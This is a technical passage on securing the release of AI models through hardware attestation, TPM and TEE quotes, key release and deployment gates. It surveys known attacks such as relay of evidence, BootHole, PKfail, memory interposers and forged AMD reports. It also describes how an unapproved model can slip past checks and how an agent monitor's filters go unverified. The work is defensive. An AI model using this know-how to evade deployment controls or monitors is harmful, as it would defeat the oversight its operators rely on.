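An auditor who runs the approved model on the same input may get a different answer, even if the original outcome was bound to a quote, because many models generate text partly at random. Sokolov notes that the quote would still tie the recorded outcome to the recorded state of the machine.

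### One quote for many records

Requesting a new hardware quote for every record would slow down a busy system. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) avoids this by using the hardware to certify a signing key. KNOX is an isolated environment where regulators can examine AI agents before release. It runs the agents in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology, with an H100 GPU, and a monitor checks each action against a list of what the user's request requires.

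At startup, KNOX creates a key pair inside the protected virtual machine. The private key signs each record. The monitor also links the records in a hash chain, much like the state chain for approvals. A single hardware quote covers the public key and the final value of the chain. A regulator who accepts the quote can verify all the records with the public key and use the chain to detect any that were removed or reordered.

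In the prototype, a hardware attestation took roughly 4 milliseconds and a signature with the certified key took about 0.1 milliseconds. A thousand attestations would therefore take about 4 seconds, while one attestation and a thousand signatures would take about 0.1 seconds. Monitoring and record-keeping added less than 1% to the time the agents needed.

A release gate could sign its receipts in this way. It would request its quote as soon as it creates the key, because the loader can't wait until the end of a long session. Each restart creates a new key, so the gate would also have to keep the earlier public keys and their quotes to verify last month's receipt when it reloads the current model.

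The quote certifies a key that the virtual machine holds after starting with known software, but it does not cover everything the software does later. In KNOX, the quote measures the kernel and the initial files. For each request, KNOX then sets operating-system filters that limit what the agent's tools can do, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote does not prove these filters were installed. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden actions, while the monitor and filters together stopped all of them. The regulator therefore could not verify the part of the system needed to stop the other 26%. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the filters to one of the measurement registers that TDX can update while the virtual machine runs. A company whose gate downloads settings after startup should add those settings to such a register too.

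### Relayed evidence

Suppose an attacker has altered server 7 but not server 8. When the verifier challenges server 7, the altered software forwards the nonce to server 8, collects a quote and log, and returns them as its own. The nonce is fresh, the signature comes from one of the company's TPMs and every measurement is correct, but the evidence describes server 8. A nonce cannot prevent this relay attack because the attacker passes messages on as they arrive.

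Checking which TPM signed the quote helps if the verifier knows which server it meant to challenge. But the load balancer also has to know that the connection it is about to use ends at that server. Spina and colleagues therefore require the evidence to contain a commitment to the connection's public key. With nonce *n* and public key *P*, the server can put this value in its quote:

*b* = *H*(*n* ‖ *P*)

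The load balancer opens a connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and records the public key that the other end presents. It accepts the evidence only if the quote contains the right *b* for that key. If server 7 relays a quote from server 8, the quote contains the *b* for server 8's key. Server 7 can't complete a connection with that key because it doesn't have the private half. It could pass the encrypted traffic to server 8, but then server 8's approved model would answer.

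This protection requires that the program requesting quotes on server 8 never accept a public key from another machine. Otherwise, server 7 could have its own key certified. The private key must also stay on server 8. Spina and colleagues consider a key safer in hardware-isolated storage than in memory that the kernel can read, and they require the operator to disclose which it uses.

When the server sends its evidence also matters. Some designs include it in the messages that set up the connection, and others send it afterwards. Spina and colleagues report that the attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, formally proved certain designs that send evidence during setup vulnerable to relay attacks and found sending it afterwards secure. Sending it after setup is the better choice for a new gate.

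Ordinary network equipment can break the binding without any attack. Many load balancers end the user's TLS connection and open another to the server, so the user sees the load balancer's key, which does not match the quote. This is acceptable in the example because the company owns the load balancer, which is the relying party. It checks the servers, and users trust the company to run it properly. If users had to verify the server themselves, the company could use a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, but it couldn't route requests by their content.

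TLS also lets two machines resume an old session without repeating the full setup. The load balancer would then rely on evidence from the first connection, which may be hours old. Spina and colleagues suggest turning resumption off, limiting it to one reporting interval, or checking the server's status again before sending data. They also rule out a faster option that sends data in the first message, because an attacker can record that message and resend it, possibly to another server in the same group.

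### After the machine has started

An attacker can take control of a server after it boots correctly. If the attacker exploits a flaw in the serving program and changes its memory, no new program starts and the boot registers keep their values. A later quote, even with a fresh nonce, would contain the same good measurements as before. Repeating the boot check every minute therefore adds little unless the server also takes new measurements.

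The MITRE framework adds measurements of the running system. The server hashes tables that direct the kernel's work, lists the kernel's loaded modules and compares both with expected values. It also checks for unexpected programs and network connections. These checks run every 60 seconds by default, and an operator can request an extra one at any time. A release gate could require an extra check immediately before it loads a new model.

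These checks may examine gigabytes of kernel memory, too much to send to another machine each minute. Spina and colleagues therefore run the program that evaluates the measurements inside the protected environment or next to it, and send out only its signed result. This also keeps private details of the system from outsiders. However, an intruder can reach the program more easily there, so it should run at a higher privilege level than the kernel it examines, an arrangement the framework allows.

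Each verdict is a pass, an alert or a failure. Alerts let operators learn what behaviour is normal before they enforce a rule, but altered firmware or an unexpected program image is always a failure. After a failure, the framework withdraws trust at once and recommends replacing the virtual machine instead of repairing it. The replacement must pass all the checks from the beginning.

An attacker might stop the reports, so the framework also withdraws trust after a period of silence. Its recommended limit is twice the reporting interval. With reports every 60 seconds, a server that last reported at 14:00:00 loses its trusted status at 14:02:00. An attacker who silences the server immediately after a good report still has two minutes. The company should also keep the server's access credentials short-lived, because a credential valid for a day would still work after the server lost its trusted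 status. Spina and colleagues suggest a maximum credential lifetime of two to three reporting intervals.

The two-minute limit leaves little room for network faults. If the 14:01 report is lost, trust expires at 14:02:00, just as the next report is due, and a one-second delay would take the server out of service. The 40 servers send 57,600 reports a day, so a network that loses one in 10,000 would lose about six a day. Each server should resend a report until the verifier acknowledges it. A fault at the verifier would interrupt reporting from all 40 servers at once, so the company also needs a second verifier on a separate network connection.

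Repeated checks can miss an attack that leaves programs and kernel tables unchanged. Spina and colleagues mention that Linux tracing features can redirect kernel functions without changing the tables, which a server detects only if it also lists the active hooks. They exclude attacks that change only data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. A release gate may hold a similar flag in memory to record that a model has passed. An intruder could set that flag to true without altering any program, so the gate should keep the time between check and load short, and the loader should require a signed receipt instead of reading a flag. Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory when a model loads, and repeating this periodically could detect a later swap.

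### Keeping the reference values current

Reference values go out of date with every update. Suppose the firmware supplier fixes a security hole and the company installs the new version on all 40 servers overnight. The firmware's digest changes, so the final register value changes too. In the morning the verifier rejects every server, causing an outage even though nobody has attacked anything.

To avoid this, the company has to obtain the new measurement before it rolls out the update. It can use a value signed by the supplier, or install the update on one isolated server and read the event log. It then adds the new value to the verifier's list, updates the servers in groups and removes the old value once the last group has finished.

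If the verifier checks only the final register, the number of permitted values grows quickly. Three firmware versions, two boot loaders and four kernels produce 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible values. If the verifier reads the event log, it needs only 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 digests. With IMA, the verifier almost has to read the log, because programs may start in a different order each time and produce a different register value even when every program is approved.

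Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to test for an exact value, membership of a set, a range, or agreement with another part of the evidence. The looser tests are easier to maintain but let more through:

| Rule | Work after an update | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| One exact value | Replace the value at the moment of the update | Nothing else, but servers fail during the change |
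| A set of values | Add the new value, then remove the old one | Old versions that nobody removed, and untested combinations |
| A minimum version | Raise the minimum when an update fixes a security hole | Any newer version, including one that the company has not tested |

The most likely mistake is leaving old reference values in place, because doing so causes no visible trouble. An attacker can then put last year's firmware back on server 7, exploit its known security hole and still produce evidence that passes. Each reference value should have an expiry date, perhaps 14 days after its replacement arrives, and the verifier should also enforce a minimum firmware version. Spina and colleagues use minimum versions in this way for processors and GPUs.

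Whoever can edit the reference values can approve an altered gate. In the MITRE framework, the platform supplier signs the values for the kernel and monitoring software, and a customer's administrator cannot override them. The example company can put the digest of its own gate program in a list that three of the five approvers must sign. The pipeline administrator can then install a new version of the gate but cannot make the verifier accept it.

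The pattern of failures often shows the cause. If many servers fail with the same unknown firmware digest on the same night, somebody has probably installed an update without telling the verifier's operators. If one server fails with a digest that appears nowhere else, the operators should take it out of service and preserve its log before anyone restarts it.

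## Known weaknesses of boot and attestation hardware

A quote can have a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurements and still misrepresent server 7. The server may have started old software that the verifier still accepts, or somebody may have tampered with its TPM. An attacker who holds the signing key can forge the quote without any server. Some of these attacks need only an administrator's login, and others need a few minutes of access to the inside of the server.

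### Old boot software with valid signatures

In July 2020 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the boot loader on most Linux systems. GRUB2 reads its settings from an unsigned text file, and a malformed file could make it run an attacker's code before the operating system started. The attacker needed administrator rights to edit the file, but no equipment. Secure boot did not stop the attack, because GRUB2's signature was still valid. The flaw affected nearly every Linux distribution, as well as Windows machines whose firmware accepted the Microsoft certificate for Linux boot loaders.

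Distributors soon released fixed versions, but an attacker could replay the old version by putting it back in the boot chain. Preventing this requires adding the old version to the firmware's revocation list.

That list is small, typically 32 KB. The developers of shim, a program that starts GRUB2 on many Linux systems, calculated that the three certificates and 150 file digests added for BootHole alone took up about a third of the space. Revocation can also stop a machine from starting if it still has the old boot loader, so each owner has to update the boot loader before revoking the old one. The updates themselves stopped some Red Hat servers from restarting.

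BlackLotus exploited the same delay on Windows. It is a bootkit, malicious software that takes control before the operating system starts, and criminals were selling it for $5,000 by late 2022. The security company ESET confirmed in March 2023 that it could bypass secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw in January 2022 but had not revoked the old boot programs, so BlackLotus could install copies of them that secure boot still accepted. The attacker again needed administrator rights. Microsoft released a revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default because it would also disable older recovery disks and installation media.

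Shim's developers have since added generation numbers, which work like the security counter in Trusted Firmware-M. A short record sets the lowest number allowed for each boot component, and one number can replace a long list of digests.

The company can respond faster than the computer industry because it has only 40 servers to update. Once it has updated them, it can delete the old boot loader's digest from the verifier's reference values without waiting for the firmware's revocation list to change. It should also remove firmware certificates that its servers don't need, such as those for Windows boot programs on a Linux server.

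### Test keys in finished products

The platform key is the top-level key in secure boot, and whoever holds its private half can authorise changes to the lists of permitted and revoked software. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with test platform keys, a problem it called PKfail. The firmware supplier AMI had included such keys in its sample code, in certificates labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace them. The affected products, some dating back to 2012, included models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro.

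The private half of one key had leaked onto a public code-sharing site, so an attacker with administrator rights could use it to make a server accept a malicious boot loader. The server would still correctly report that secure boot was on. Manufacturers issued firmware with new keys, but some device models were too old to receive updates.

The TPM also records the platform key and the lists below it, and the event log normally includes the key's certificate. The verifier can therefore check all 40 servers remotely for known test keys. A safer rule is to accept only the platform key that the company expects, which it can generate and install itself.

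### The connection between the processor and the TPM

Many servers have a separate TPM chip that communicates with the processor over a few wires on the circuit board. The TPM can encrypt this traffic, but the software has to request it, and often doesn't. In 2024 a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing read a laptop's disk-encryption key from these wires in under a minute, with a device that cost less than $10.

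An attacker who can alter signals on the board can reset the TPM electrically while the processor keeps running, which clears the TPM's registers, and then send it the measurements of a normal start. Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) describes a similar attack in which someone moves the TPM to another computer and repeats the measurements from the event log. The resulting quote has a genuine signature from a genuine TPM but describes a start that never happened on that computer.

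The industry group's remedy gives each computer a host secret that only its trusted firmware can read. The TPM has an extend index that returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. Early in each start, the firmware sends a value *s*, derived from the host secret, through an encrypted session. The index then becomes:

*I* = *H*(0 ‖ *s*)

The TPM releases a protected secret, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights, only if the index equals *I*. Even an attacker who knows *I* cannot make the index equal it without *s*. Moving the TPM to another computer does not unlock the secret.

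This protects stored secrets but not quotes, because a TPM in the wrong computer will still sign its registers. A gate designer could close that gap by having the TPM also sign the index's value together with the verifier's nonce. It is harder to stop an attacker who leaves the TPM in place and alters individual measurements on the wires. To prevent that, the firmware would also have to authenticate each measurement it sends. The guidance is meant to stop only attacks that move the TPM to another computer, and the Trusted Computing Group calls its method "by no means exhaustive".

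A firmware TPM runs inside the processor and has no exposed wires, but it can still have software flaws. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) reports one in every revision up to 2025 of the reference code on which manufacturers base their TPMs. The code did not keep keys and hash calculations sufficiently separate in memory. A second advisory from the group describes a flaw that leaks information through decryption times. According to CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), an attacker with privileged access to the TPM's commands could obtain a certificate for a false key and use it to forge quotes. A pipeline administrator may have that access, and neither attack requires opening the server.

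AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* confirms that its firmware TPMs have both flaws. It lists fixes that AMD sent to computer makers on 31 May 2026 for the EPYC 4004 and 4005 server processors. Owners then have to wait for their supplier's update.

Updating the firmware does not cancel a certificate that an attacker obtained earlier. After installing the update, the company should create new attestation keys, add them to its list and remove the old ones. The timing flaw also weakens the defence against a moved TPM. It can expose the values that protect encrypted sessions, including the one in which the computer first sends the host secret to the TPM. If an attacker might have recorded that session, the company should replace the host secret too.

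### Reading encrypted memory from outside the processor

Trusted execution environments on servers encrypt their memory, so reading the memory chips should reveal nothing useful. In 2025, three attacks bypassed this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the attacks to encryption that always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. For data *D* at address *a*, the processor stores:

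*C* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*a*, *D*)

If *D* returns to the same address later, so does *C*. When there are only a few possibilities for the data, an observer can learn which encrypted values correspond to which data, and then recognise them during a secret calculation. WireTap and TEE.fail work this way. Battering RAM is an active attack, in which an interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so startup checks don't detect it.

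Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors and memory types. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts the cost of that attack at less than 50 euros, and The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of TEE.fail at under $1,000. Earlier estimates for this kind of equipment were around $170,000.

| Attack | Memory | Protection it broke | Equipment | Attestation keys at risk |
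|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | SGX |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Inexpensive parts bought online | SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX |

The attestation keys matter more to a release gate than the rest of the data. On SGX and TDX, the key that signs reports is in main memory, so an attacker who can read the memory can take the key. WireTap extracted one from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted, The Hacker News reported. TEE.fail obtained keys from fully updated machines, so checking for the latest firmware would not have exposed reports forged with those keys.

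The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its software. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail requires both the interposer and a compromised operating-system kernel, and takes about three minutes. In the example company, a technician would need a pipeline administrator's help, but someone who buys their own server has both kinds of access from the start.

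TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation, although it did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. With a stolen processor key, an attacker can forge the protected virtual machine's statement about which GPU it is connected to, obtain a genuine report from any suitable GPU and run the work somewhere else. The researchers ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. An attacker could run an unapproved model in the same way while presenting evidence for an approved one. The verifier therefore needs a trustworthy processor report even when the GPU report is valid.

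### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for the TEE.fail attack, because SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on interposers that redirect memory addresses. Intel also says its memory encryption cannot prevent such attacks.

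A complete fix would need new hardware. Sakurai notes that an older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. SecurityWeek reports that one remedy from WireTap's developers is for software developers to mix random values into each encrypted block, which protects some data. That method does not help a gate designer whose server depends on the manufacturer's own signing software.

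Manufacturers sometimes fix weaknesses that require physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the secure processor, the small processor that signs SEV-SNP reports. AMD considered the attack out of scope but issued fixes in December 2025, and added a marker to the platform information so that others can check for the fixes.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises the "exaggerated promises" of companies that sell services built on secure enclaves. The criticism is fair where a customer buys such a service to protect itself against its cloud provider, because the provider's staff can open the server. A company that owns its servers can control who opens them, so the exclusion of physical attacks matters less to it.

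### Forged reports without opening the server

Two attacks published in 2026 forged AMD attestation reports with software alone, so SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent them. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors. They assume an attacker who controls the operating system and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a remote administrator can often do.

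AMD had designed these keys so that breaking old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip has a unique root secret *R*. In simplified form, firmware with security version *v*, from 0 to 255, receives a value made by hashing *R* repeatedly:

*k*<sub>v</sub> = *H*<sup>255−v</sup>(*R*)

The exponent is the number of times the processor applies the hash. Firmware at version 20 receives the result of 235 hashes. One more hash gives the value for version 19, but nobody can reverse a hash to obtain the value for version 21. A thief who has *R* can calculate the value for every version and therefore sign a report that claims any firmware version.

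AMD prevented the firmware from reading the stored root secret directly but not from altering the fuses that hold it, which let Shen and Qin recover the secret on an EPYC 7413.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage as an old attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, AMD replied that no action was necessary because that stage depended on the first. This reply is unconvincing because the chip's permanent startup code has no rollback protection, so an attacker can reinstall the old firmware, and a later update doesn't change a stolen root secret. A minimum-version rule also fails, because anyone with the stolen secret can choose which version the report contains.

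The other attack, Fabricked, interferes with how AMD processors route memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate and no physical access. Shen and Qin note that AMD has issued updates with higher security versions for several flaws in its firmware and processor microcode. Requiring a minimum version does help against a flaw of this kind, provided the attacker has not also obtained the root secret. The company should stop accepting SEV-SNP reports from Milan processors as sufficient evidence and move its gates to newer processors when it can.

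### One altered host and one stolen key

An attacker who uses BootHole to alter server 7 at first affects only that server, and would have to repeat the work to alter server 8. Server 7 might answer one user request in 40 with an unapproved model until the company notices, and the company can then erase or replace the server.

Someone who steals an attestation key can forge reports for machines that do not exist. They can sign a report describing a server with the right gate, the right firmware and working memory protection, then present it as coming from any computer. If the verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor, an attacker could use one key to get 1,000 fake servers approved. A company that sends decryption keys to any server with acceptable evidence would give all of them access to its weights. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap showed that an attacker with a stolen key could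 similarly fake proof of storing data on Crust, a storage network that relies on SGX.

Each processor key is tied to one chip, so the forged reports all carry the same chip identifier. The verifier should allow only one active server per chip and raise an alarm if a second appears. It should also compare the identifier with the server's expected network location. These checks reduce 1,000 fake servers to one, but they cannot establish whether that one is real.

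### Lists of known machines

A verifier that accepts attestation reports only from the company's own chips will reject a report signed with a key that an attacker extracted from a server bought elsewhere. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, the owner signs a certificate for each chip's identifier. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the report, then compares the report's chip identifier with the owner's certificate. In tests on Intel's SGX and TDX, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds. The Arm version has run only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

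Sakurai compares the system with several alternatives:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Coverage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Its owner | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | The verifier must trust the owner's site security |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | Its owner | SGX and TDX | Intel only |
| AMD VLEK, a replacement signing key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other companies |
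| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Chips in a shared registry | Members must verify each machine's location |

A private list is enough for 40 servers under one owner. A shared registry makes more sense when the people relying on it don't trust one another.

The list assumes that no attacker has ever had the access needed to steal a listed machine's key. A second-hand server may arrive with its key already stolen. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's keys before deployment where the hardware allows it, as SGX does. On Milan, a pipeline administrator could remotely extract the root secret from a listed server and then forge reports that match the list. VLEK doesn't solve this because, as Shen and Qin explain, AMD delivers it under the protection of the key they broke.

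Site security has to support the list. Installing an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so an unexplained gap in the server's reports deserves attention. The company can require two people for any work inside a server, and have someone inspect the memory slots before a server returns to service after an unplanned shutdown. New servers need the same inspection, because an interposer could already be installed on delivery.

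### Versions, revocation and a second root

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws that an update fixes. In an example from AMD, an administrator could load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, because the processor checked microcode signatures incorrectly. A protected virtual machine can now confirm from its attestation report that the fix is present. A minimum version is much weaker protection against TEE.fail. Intel's attestation keys change with security updates, so a key stolen before an update becomes useless once the verifier raises its minimum version. But an attacker who still has the machine can install the update and extract the new key.

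Revoking one chip's certificate is more precise, but somebody first has to learn that its key is stolen and report the theft to the manufacturer, which then needs time to act. With an owner-signed list, the company can remove the machine at once. In Sakurai's tests, checking a revocation list added less than a millisecond. The list needs an expiry date to prevent a freeze attack.

The company can also require evidence from two independent roots, such as a processor report and a quote from a separate TPM. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, binds a protected virtual machine to a TPM in the data centre in this way. A thief with only the Intel key cannot produce the TPM's signature. Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own weaknesses and are slow, taking about 550 milliseconds to produce a quote on a separate chip. That delay is trivial for a check made once a minute.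 The added weaknesses matter less if the verifier always requires both signatures, because an attacker who breaks only the TPM still cannot produce the processor's signature.

Requiring two signatures helps only if the two roots fail separately. An AMD firmware TPM runs on the same secure processor that handles SEV-SNP reports, so one flaw there could compromise both. A separate TPM from another manufacturer is more independent, but a technician who could fit an interposer could also reach the TPM's wires. Two signatures therefore protect well against a key stolen from a distant machine, but much less against someone who can open server 7.

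## Closing the other routes to production

During a busy week, the example company's 40 production servers are full, so the operators send some user requests to a research cluster. The researchers load whatever model they are studying that day, and their machines have no gate. Some users get answers from a model nobody has approved. No one has forged or replayed a token, and the log on the production servers looks normal.

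A sound token has no effect on a machine that loads models without checking for one. The designer therefore has to find every route by which a model can reach users and either close it or add a check to it.

### An inventory of routes

The designer can search for other routes to production from both ends. Starting from the users, they list every address that answers requests, every machine behind it, and every person or program that can start a model there. Starting from the weights, they list every place that stores a copy and every account that can read it. If the load balancer sends requests to 43 machines and the company knows of only 40, someone has to find out what the other three are.

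| Route | How a model avoids the check | Remedy | Sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to a server | An engineer copies weights to it and starts the serving program by hand | Remove remote shells or restrict their use | A serving program that no deployment job started |
| Second registry | A deployment job fetches models from a store with no gate | Let production servers read from one registry only | Large downloads from another address |
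| Research cluster that takes user traffic | Its machines load models with a research approval or none | Send user requests only to servers with a production certificate | User requests in research logs |
| Adapter or prompt changed after release | The serving program picks up the change while it runs | Forbid such changes without a new approval | Files in use that differ from the manifest |
| Cached old model | A server reloads a withdrawn model from its own disk | Check cached files like new ones and delete withdrawn models | An old root digest on a running server |
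| Edited gate policy | Somebody adds an exception or a permitted key | Require several people to approve each edit | A changed policy digest |
| Gate that permits everything when unreachable | An outage switches off the check | Refuse new models during an outage | Models loaded while the gate was down |

Closing these routes one at a time leaves open any that the designer has missed. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a more general remedy. A job on Borg, the system that runs Google's internal services, needs cryptographic credentials to prove its identity to other services. Borg's central controller issues them only after the job passes a policy check. The same program started elsewhere doesn't get the credentials, so it can't use them to reach user data.

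The example company could have its gate obtain a certificate for each server that has loaded an approved model. The certificate would be valid for an hour and renewable while that model runs. If the load balancer sends requests only to servers with a current certificate, the research cluster gets no overflow traffic, even if the designer never knew the cluster existed. An engineer could still give the cluster its own public address, so the company also needs to control who can create public addresses.

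### Where to put the check

The company can check a model when it enters a trusted registry, when the cluster starts a job, or when a server loads the weights.

Tan and colleagues put their gate at the first point, which they call promotion. The gate examines artifacts before training and fine-tuning as well as before deployment, so it can stop a suspect adapter before anyone combines it with the company's model. In their walkthrough, a team downloads an unsigned model and tokenizer from a public hub, in a file format that allows code to run during loading. The gate scans the files, quarantines them and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the company has a sandbox, the gate can load the model there and block it if it tries to contact the network.

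Quarantine makes sense at promotion because no user is waiting and a person has time to look. But it could become a backlog that staff clear without reading. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often the gate quarantines harmless files and how often its records contain useful advice. A check at promotion also can't prevent someone from changing the files later or serving a model from another store.

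Google's check happens at the second point, cluster admission. By default, it requires that:

- Google can trace the container image to its source code.
- The code comes from a defined place in the company's repository, which generally means that another engineer has reviewed it.
- The job's settings have gone through the same review.

The check applies even to employees authorised to deploy the service. Changing a service's policy is a code change that needs review, which addresses the edited-policy route in the inventory.

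Exceptions are harder to control. Google allows looser rules for jobs without access to sensitive data, and a service with a good enough reason can opt out of blocking. The policy is attached to the identity a job runs under, so a development job and a production job can run the same program under different rules. This is safe as long as the development identity can't reach user data. The research cluster in the opening example became dangerous when its operators gave it user traffic but kept its research rules.

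A separate process checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. If a release gate worked this way, a withdrawn model could keep serving users for up to a day, plus the time its owners took to act. The example company can check its 40 servers every hour and withhold the next certificate from any that fail.

*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) explains that Google first ran Binary Authorization in a dry-run mode, which logs violations without blocking them. The operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so new projects now usually begin blocking violations after a brief trial. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend policies that cover a whole part of the organisation, so that new projects fall under them automatically. A policy that lists existing servers by name would not cover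 servers added later.

Admission control has a particular weakness with large models, because the container image often holds only the serving program, which downloads the weights after it starts. The cluster can verify the image's digest without checking the 140 GB of weights downloaded later.

| Place | What the check can examine | What can go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion to a registry | The files, with time for scans and human review | Somebody changes the files or uses another registry |
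| Cluster admission | The container image, the settings and the job's identity | The job downloads different weights |
| Loading on the server | The bytes that the server is about to run | An intruder changes the model in memory |

The load-time check should determine whether a model may run, because it comes closest to use and covers all the files. It depends on the gate program being unaltered, which the company can verify through host attestation. The earlier checks are still worth having because they find mistakes when they are easier to fix. A missing signature found at promotion might take an engineer an afternoon to fix, but one found at load time stops a rollout to 40 servers.

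### Between checking a file and using it

Even with a load-time gate, the serving program can load different bytes from the ones the gate approved. If the gate hashes the weights on disk and the serving program then opens the same files, anyone who can write to the disk can replace them between the check and the load.

This interval is long for large models. Even with parallel hashing, the first bytes the gate hashes stay on disk for about half a minute before the serving program reads them. If the server caches its files and restarts weeks later without checking them again, the interval lasts weeks.

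The simplest remedy is to mount the weights as read-only, but the server's administrator can usually reverse that setting. If the files are on a network drive, another machine may still have permission to change them. A stronger method checks each block of data against a signed tree of hashes whenever a program reads it. Apple's Signed System Volume protects operating-system files this way. *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes Apple's cloud service for AI requests, says that code and model files on the service's servers have the same integrity protection.

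Alternatively, the gate can check the bytes that the server loads. It reads one portion of a file into memory that other programs cannot write to, hashes that copy and compares the digest with the manifest. It then sends the same copy to the GPU without rereading the disk, which also saves time. If a later portion fails the check, the gate must discard everything it has already loaded. Hashing the weights in GPU memory, as Sentry does, has a similar effect.

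The gate should repeat the check at every restart. It shouldn't rely on a stored record of an earlier pass, since whoever can replace the files can probably write the record too. The designer also needs to look for derived copies. Some serving programs save an optimised version of a model so that it loads faster. If the program loads this version after a restart, the gate may have checked only the original weights and not the files the server is running. The company can add the optimised files to the manifest or delete them at each start.

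### Encrypting the weights until release

The strongest design keeps the weights encrypted everywhere and gives a server the decryption key only after the server passes the checks. A forgotten registry or research machine may still hold a copy of the files but can't run them.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes such a system for a company that supplies a proprietary model to run on somebody else's servers. It works as follows:

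1. The model's supplier builds and signs an image of the virtual machine that will run the model. It also encrypts the model and decides under what conditions a server may have the key, then puts the key and these conditions in a key management service.
2. The operator of the servers configures the firmware and operating system and switches on the GPU's confidential mode.
3. The operator starts a protected virtual machine from the approved image.
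4. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and itself, all tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and policy.
6. The key broker, a part of the key management service, confirms who is requesting the key and what the verifier decided.
7. The broker sends the key into the virtual machine through a secure channel.
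8. The virtual machine reads the model inside protected memory.
9. The service starts to accept users' requests.

This flow has no approval token. The key depends on the server's evidence, the requester's identity and the supplier's policy, so a server that passes attestation could obtain the key to a model that the approvers have since rejected, unless somebody also changes the policy. A release gate would add the token at step 6. Each release would have its own key, and the broker would send the key for approval 118 only to a server that passes attestation and is on that token's host list. The broker could also compare the token's approval number with the latest one in its own database, which restoring a server's disk doesn't affect.

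The broker has to make sure that only the attested program can read its reply. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a design in which the protected program creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The key service encrypts the model's key with that public key, so other programs on the server can relay the message but can't decrypt it.

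Encryption does not stop a server from running another model whose weights are already readable, such as one from a public hub, so the company still needs the load balancer to refuse servers without a certificate.

### What key release cannot stop

Anyone who has a copy of the weights made before encryption can use it without a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that weights are normally unencrypted when training ends, and that an insecure backup can undo all the later protection. They suggest either destroying the readable copies as soon as the encrypted version exists or training in a protected environment. Destroying the copies is more practical for the example company, but the evaluators have to run the model before anyone can approve its release. The company can encrypt the weights as soon as training ends and issue a separate approval that releases the key only to the test servers.

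Whoever administers the key service can also get round it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator's account at a cloud provider, edits the policy to give himself access and decrypts the weights. No server has to fail its attestation for this to happen. They compare three places for the service:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
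| The cloud provider that runs the model | Built-in support for attestation | The provider or a stolen administrator account can release keys |
| A machine that the model's owner controls | Independent of the cloud account | The owner has to build the service and check attestation correctly |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Difficult to keep the key through a restart |

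Moving the service to the owner's machine does not eliminate the risk of an attacker editing the policy, because that machine has its own administrators. The company should require three approvers for policy changes as well as for releases, and nobody should be able to change the policy through the server's operating system alone.

The key service's list of permitted software can go out of date, just as the verifier's reference values can. Whoever retires a flawed version of the protected program has to remove it from that list too, or an attacker can start that version and use the flaw to steal the weights.

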